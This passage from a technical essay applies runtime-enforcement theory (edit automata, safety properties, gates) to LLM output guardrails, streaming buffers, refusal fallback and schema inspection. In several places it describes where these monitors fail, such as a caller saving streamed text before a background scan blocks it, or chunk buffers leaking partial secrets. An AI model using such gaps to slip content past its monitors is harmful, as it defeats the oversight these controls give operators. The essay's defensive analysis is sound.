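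The extra power comes mainly from delay. Bauer and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties if the program can perform its actions in any order and the automaton must pass on each action of a compliant run as it happens.

They also found a way around this for programs whose runs always end with a stop action that the monitor sees first. The monitor can then pass everything on immediately and insert any missing actions when the program tries to stop too early. The bank's chatbot could use this method for the lenient rule that allows a scam message if a warning follows. The software would stream the reply as usual and add a warning if the model tried to finish without one. The method would fail if the connection dropped before the end, and it only works for rules that extra text can satisfy.

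Soundness doesn't determine what a monitor should output after a violation. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried to prove, as an exercise, that the apple automaton follows from the theorem about edit automata, and found that it doesn't. If a customer takes one apple, browses, then pays for two apples and takes them, the hand-drawn apple automaton issues a warning and then completes the sale of two apples. The automaton built by following the theorem's proof outputs nothing, because no initial part of the run complies. So a proof that a monitor enforces a policy doesn't determine whether the caller gets silence, an apology or a different answer after a violation.

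### Holding back a response

The simplest way to apply this to a chatbot is to collect the whole reply, have a guard judge it, and release either all of it or none. The reader then receives a compliant reply or nothing, and compliant replies arrive unchanged. If the guard is exact, this enforces any decidable policy on finished messages, including policies under which later text can redeem earlier text. The bank's lenient rule shows the difference:

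| Method | Scam message, then a warning | Scam message alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reply at the scam message | Wrongly stops it | Stops it in time |
| Stream the reply and judge it at the end | Delivers it | Finds the violation too late |
| Hold the reply and judge it at the end | Delivers it | Withholds it |

Holding the reply also prevents partial leaks, such as the three digits that the access-code automaton lets through.

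With a perfect judge, the software could follow the construction by Ligatti and colleagues and stream the reply normally, pausing only from the end of the scam message until the warning was complete. Real classifiers are imperfect, and those trained on complete responses do worse on partial ones, so holding the whole reply gives them an easier task. But a guard that misclassifies a harmful JSON object as harmless will still release it after the delay.

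Holding back text delays the response. The average response in SentGuard's speed tests had 160 tokens, so at 40 tokens per second a reader would wait four seconds instead of seeing the first words almost at once. Structured output, the format that causes the trouble with refusals, is also one of the easiest to hold back. The delay matters much less there because the program receiving the output usually has to wait for the complete object anyway.

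### Buffers of a sentence or so

SentGuard is a compromise between streaming and holding the whole reply. It holds back about ten tokens at a time and shows each chunk only after checking it. At 40 tokens per second, the first chunk appears after about 0.3 seconds.

Yu and colleagues estimate that the 16 checks in an average response would add 576 milliseconds if the chatbot paused for each one, but 36 milliseconds if it kept writing while they ran. At 320 tokens per second, the chatbot finishes a chunk slightly before the check on the previous one is done, and the added delay rises from 36 to 102.5 milliseconds.

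A buffer that releases a reply in chunks can enforce fewer rules than one that holds the whole reply. The reply might end after any chunk, so the text released up to that point has to comply by itself. The chunk buffer is therefore sound and transparent only for rules under which every compliant reply would still comply if cut off at the end of any chunk. The bank's lenient rule would meet this condition if the warning always came in the same chunk as the scam message, but it doesn't if the warning comes two sentences later.

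A similar effect occurs with the access code. If "7391" falls within one chunk, the buffer can withhold the entire code. Even if the rule also covers "7, 3, 9, 1", each comma ends a chunk, so the buffer releases the first three digits before the monitor can recognise a violation.

Companies that sell guardrails let developers choose how much text to hold back. Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the guardrail holds one or more chunks until it has scanned them. In the second mode, it sends every chunk immediately, scans in the background and blocks later chunks if it finds a problem. AWS warns that inappropriate content may get through before the scan finishes. It also doesn't mask sensitive information in this mode, presumably because it has already sent the text.

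*Streaming vs Blocking*, a guide to OpenAI's guardrails software, describes a similar choice for developers. By default, the user sees nothing until all the checks are complete. With streaming on, the checks run in the background, and forbidden content "may briefly appear". That may be tolerable when the user is an innocent customer, but a caller trying to extract the content can save the stream as it arrives. A background scan is therefore weaker than Schneider's execution monitor, which checks each step before it happens.

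### How Anthropic's refusals fit

Anthropic's API combines several of these methods. When a classifier stops a response partway, developers can have the API pass the request to another Claude model, which is called fallback. They can list up to three models or let Anthropic choose one based on the type of refusal. For some types, Anthropic recommends no other model, and the refusal stands.

What happens to the partial text depends on whether the caller is streaming. If not, the reply omits the partial text, and the second model answers without seeing it. If the caller is streaming, the text already sent stays in the reply, a marker shows where the first model stopped, and the second model continues from there. In the terms of enforcement theory:

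| What happens | Type of intervention |
|---|---|
| A response stops partway with a refusal signal | Truncation |
| The caller's program discards the partial text, as Anthropic advises | Suppression after delivery |
| A non-streaming reply with fallback omits the partial text | Suppression before delivery |
| Another model answers | Insertion |

Discarding text after delivery protects a company's customers if the company's program waits before showing them anything, but it doesn't stop a caller who wants the text. Non-streaming fallback comes closest to a full edit automaton because the caller receives a replacement instead of the rejected text.

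The replacement needs checking too. Bauer and colleagues warn that running one edit automaton after another doesn't always enforce both policies, because the second might insert something the first forbids. In Anthropic's system, the second model can also refuse, and the request then goes to the next model on the developer's list. If they all refuse, the caller receives the last refusal. The API rejects a request at the outset if any listed model doesn't support a feature the request uses.

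Insertion could ease the conflict between refusing and completing a schema, because a second model may be able to give a harmless answer in the required form. The caller can also tell that a second model answered, because Anthropic labels the reply with the name of the model that produced it. A model trained with CodeShield, however, returns harmless code with no explanation.

### Actions that nobody can take back

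Holding back an action works only if the monitor can decide whether to allow it before anything outside the program has to respond. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, see what the program does with it, and then decide whether to send the message. Insertion has limits too. For instance, a monitor can't add a signed document without the secret key.

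This is why Ray's monitor for AI agents, which acts just before each step, can exactly enforce only safety properties. Ray calls it a gate, and lets it substitute another action as well as block one. Take the rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation:

1. Suppose the agent is going to pay and then confirm. This run complies, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment.
2. Suppose instead that the agent is going to pay and never confirm. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate has exactly the same information, so it allows the payment again.
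3. The money has gone and no confirmation follows, so the agent has broken the rule.

An edit automaton could hold the payment until the agent tried to confirm it. Ray points out that this assumes the payment can wait, which an irreversible action cannot. The confirmation may also depend on the recipient having the money, in which case holding the payment would prevent the confirmation. Substituting another action doesn't help either, because an equivalent payment raises the same problem and anything else would alter a run that might have complied.

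The general proof repeats this reasoning at every step. If a policy isn't a safety property, it forbids some endless run x₁x₂x₃… even though every prefix of that run can still be extended to a permitted one. When the agent proposes xₜ, a transparent gate has to allow it, because x₁…xₜ is also the beginning of a permitted run. This holds for every t, so the gate allows the entire forbidden run. A randomized gate does no better, because transparency requires it to allow each of these steps with probability 1.

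Like a payment, text can't be taken back once it appears on a reader's screen. A chatbot that streams its reply token by token is therefore like Ray's gate, while one that holds back its reply is like the edit automaton. An agent that uses tools is in between, because software can check a whole email before sending it but can't recall it afterwards.

### Inspecting the schema before generation

The other option is to look for trouble in the schema itself. Let L be the set of outputs that the schema allows and F the set of texts that contain a phrase from a forbidden list. A provider might ask two questions:

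- Could the output contain a listed phrase? It could if L ∩ F is not empty.
- Must the output contain one? It must if every member of L is in F.

An algorithm can answer both. Schemas usually correspond to context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. A list of phrases is simpler, so a finite automaton can search for the phrases, as the four-state automaton did for 7391. A classic result in formal language theory gives a way to compare the two.

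For each part of the grammar, the algorithm finds every pair of states p and q such that some text permitted by that part takes the automaton from p to q. It starts with the fixed text and works up to the parts built from other parts, until it finds no new pairs. It always finishes because there are only finitely many combinations of grammar parts and state pairs. The output could contain a listed phrase if some text permitted by the whole grammar takes the automaton from its starting state to "found". The output must contain one if every permitted text does.

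The bakery wants to keep the word "marzipan" out of its product labels, with or without a capital letter. Here are the results for several schemas:

| What the schema requires | Could the output contain "marzipan"? | Must it? |
|---|---|---|
| A covering, either "Icing" or "Buttercream" | No | No |
| A covering, either "Icing" or "Marzipan" | Yes | No |
| A covering, which can only be "Marzipan" | Yes | Yes |
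| "Icing" or "Buttercream", and a free text note | Yes | No |
| A true-or-false field called "marzipan_free" | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row shows why the first question is of little use. A free text field can hold anything, so it can take the automaton to "found" for every phrase on every list. The contact schema for the sales email would get the same answer, because its name field could contain a marzipan recipe. A limit on the field can change the answer. For example, a note of at most five characters can't contain "marzipan".

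The second question has the opposite weakness. Only the fixed parts of a schema can produce a "yes", because a free text field can also be empty or contain something harmless. The caller wrote the fixed parts and already knows what they contain, and they may be harmless too, like the allergy label in the last row. The information the caller wants from the model is in the free text or in the choice between options. For example, a search for 7391 would not flag a schema whose only field is "code_starts_with_7".

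A provider might describe forbidden content with a second context-free grammar instead of a list of phrases. No algorithm can then determine, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether any text fits both. The proof relies on a puzzle that the mathematician Emil Post showed in 1946 has no general solution method. The puzzle uses a set of dominoes, each with one string on top and another below, and the player can use as many copies of each domino as necessary. The aim is to line up some dominoes so that the top and bottom rows spell the same text.

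For example, suppose domino 1 has "a" above "ab", and domino 2 has "ba" above "a". If they are placed in the order 1, 2, both rows spell "aba". Suppose also that one grammar produces the top row of any arrangement followed by the domino numbers in reverse, and another does the same for the bottom row. Both can produce "aba21". In general, the two grammars share a text exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that could always tell whether two grammars overlap could also tell whether any such puzzle has a solution.

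This result matters less for simple schemas. If a schema doesn't allow unlimited nesting, a finite automaton can recognise its outputs, which makes comparison with a context-free grammar possible again. But if the schema has a free text field, the answer would still nearly always be "yes".

Inspection is more useful for finding schemas that leave the model no acceptable answer. In the third row of the table, every valid output breaks the bakery's rule. A provider could reject such a schema before generation, or add "Declined" to the permitted values. It could also check whether a schema permits any refusal from a standard list. The schema that allows only "Icing" or "Marzipan" would fail that test, so the provider would know that a refusal needs a separate channel.

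To determine what content a schema requests, a provider needs a classifier that considers the schema's meaning. Anthropic's classifiers appear to do this in one case. They can decline requests that would make Claude reproduce its internal reasoning, and Anthropic lists a "reasoning" field in JSON output among the common causes of these refusals. Unlike a phrase search, such a classifier can misjudge the meaning of its input, as the guard in the study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues often did.
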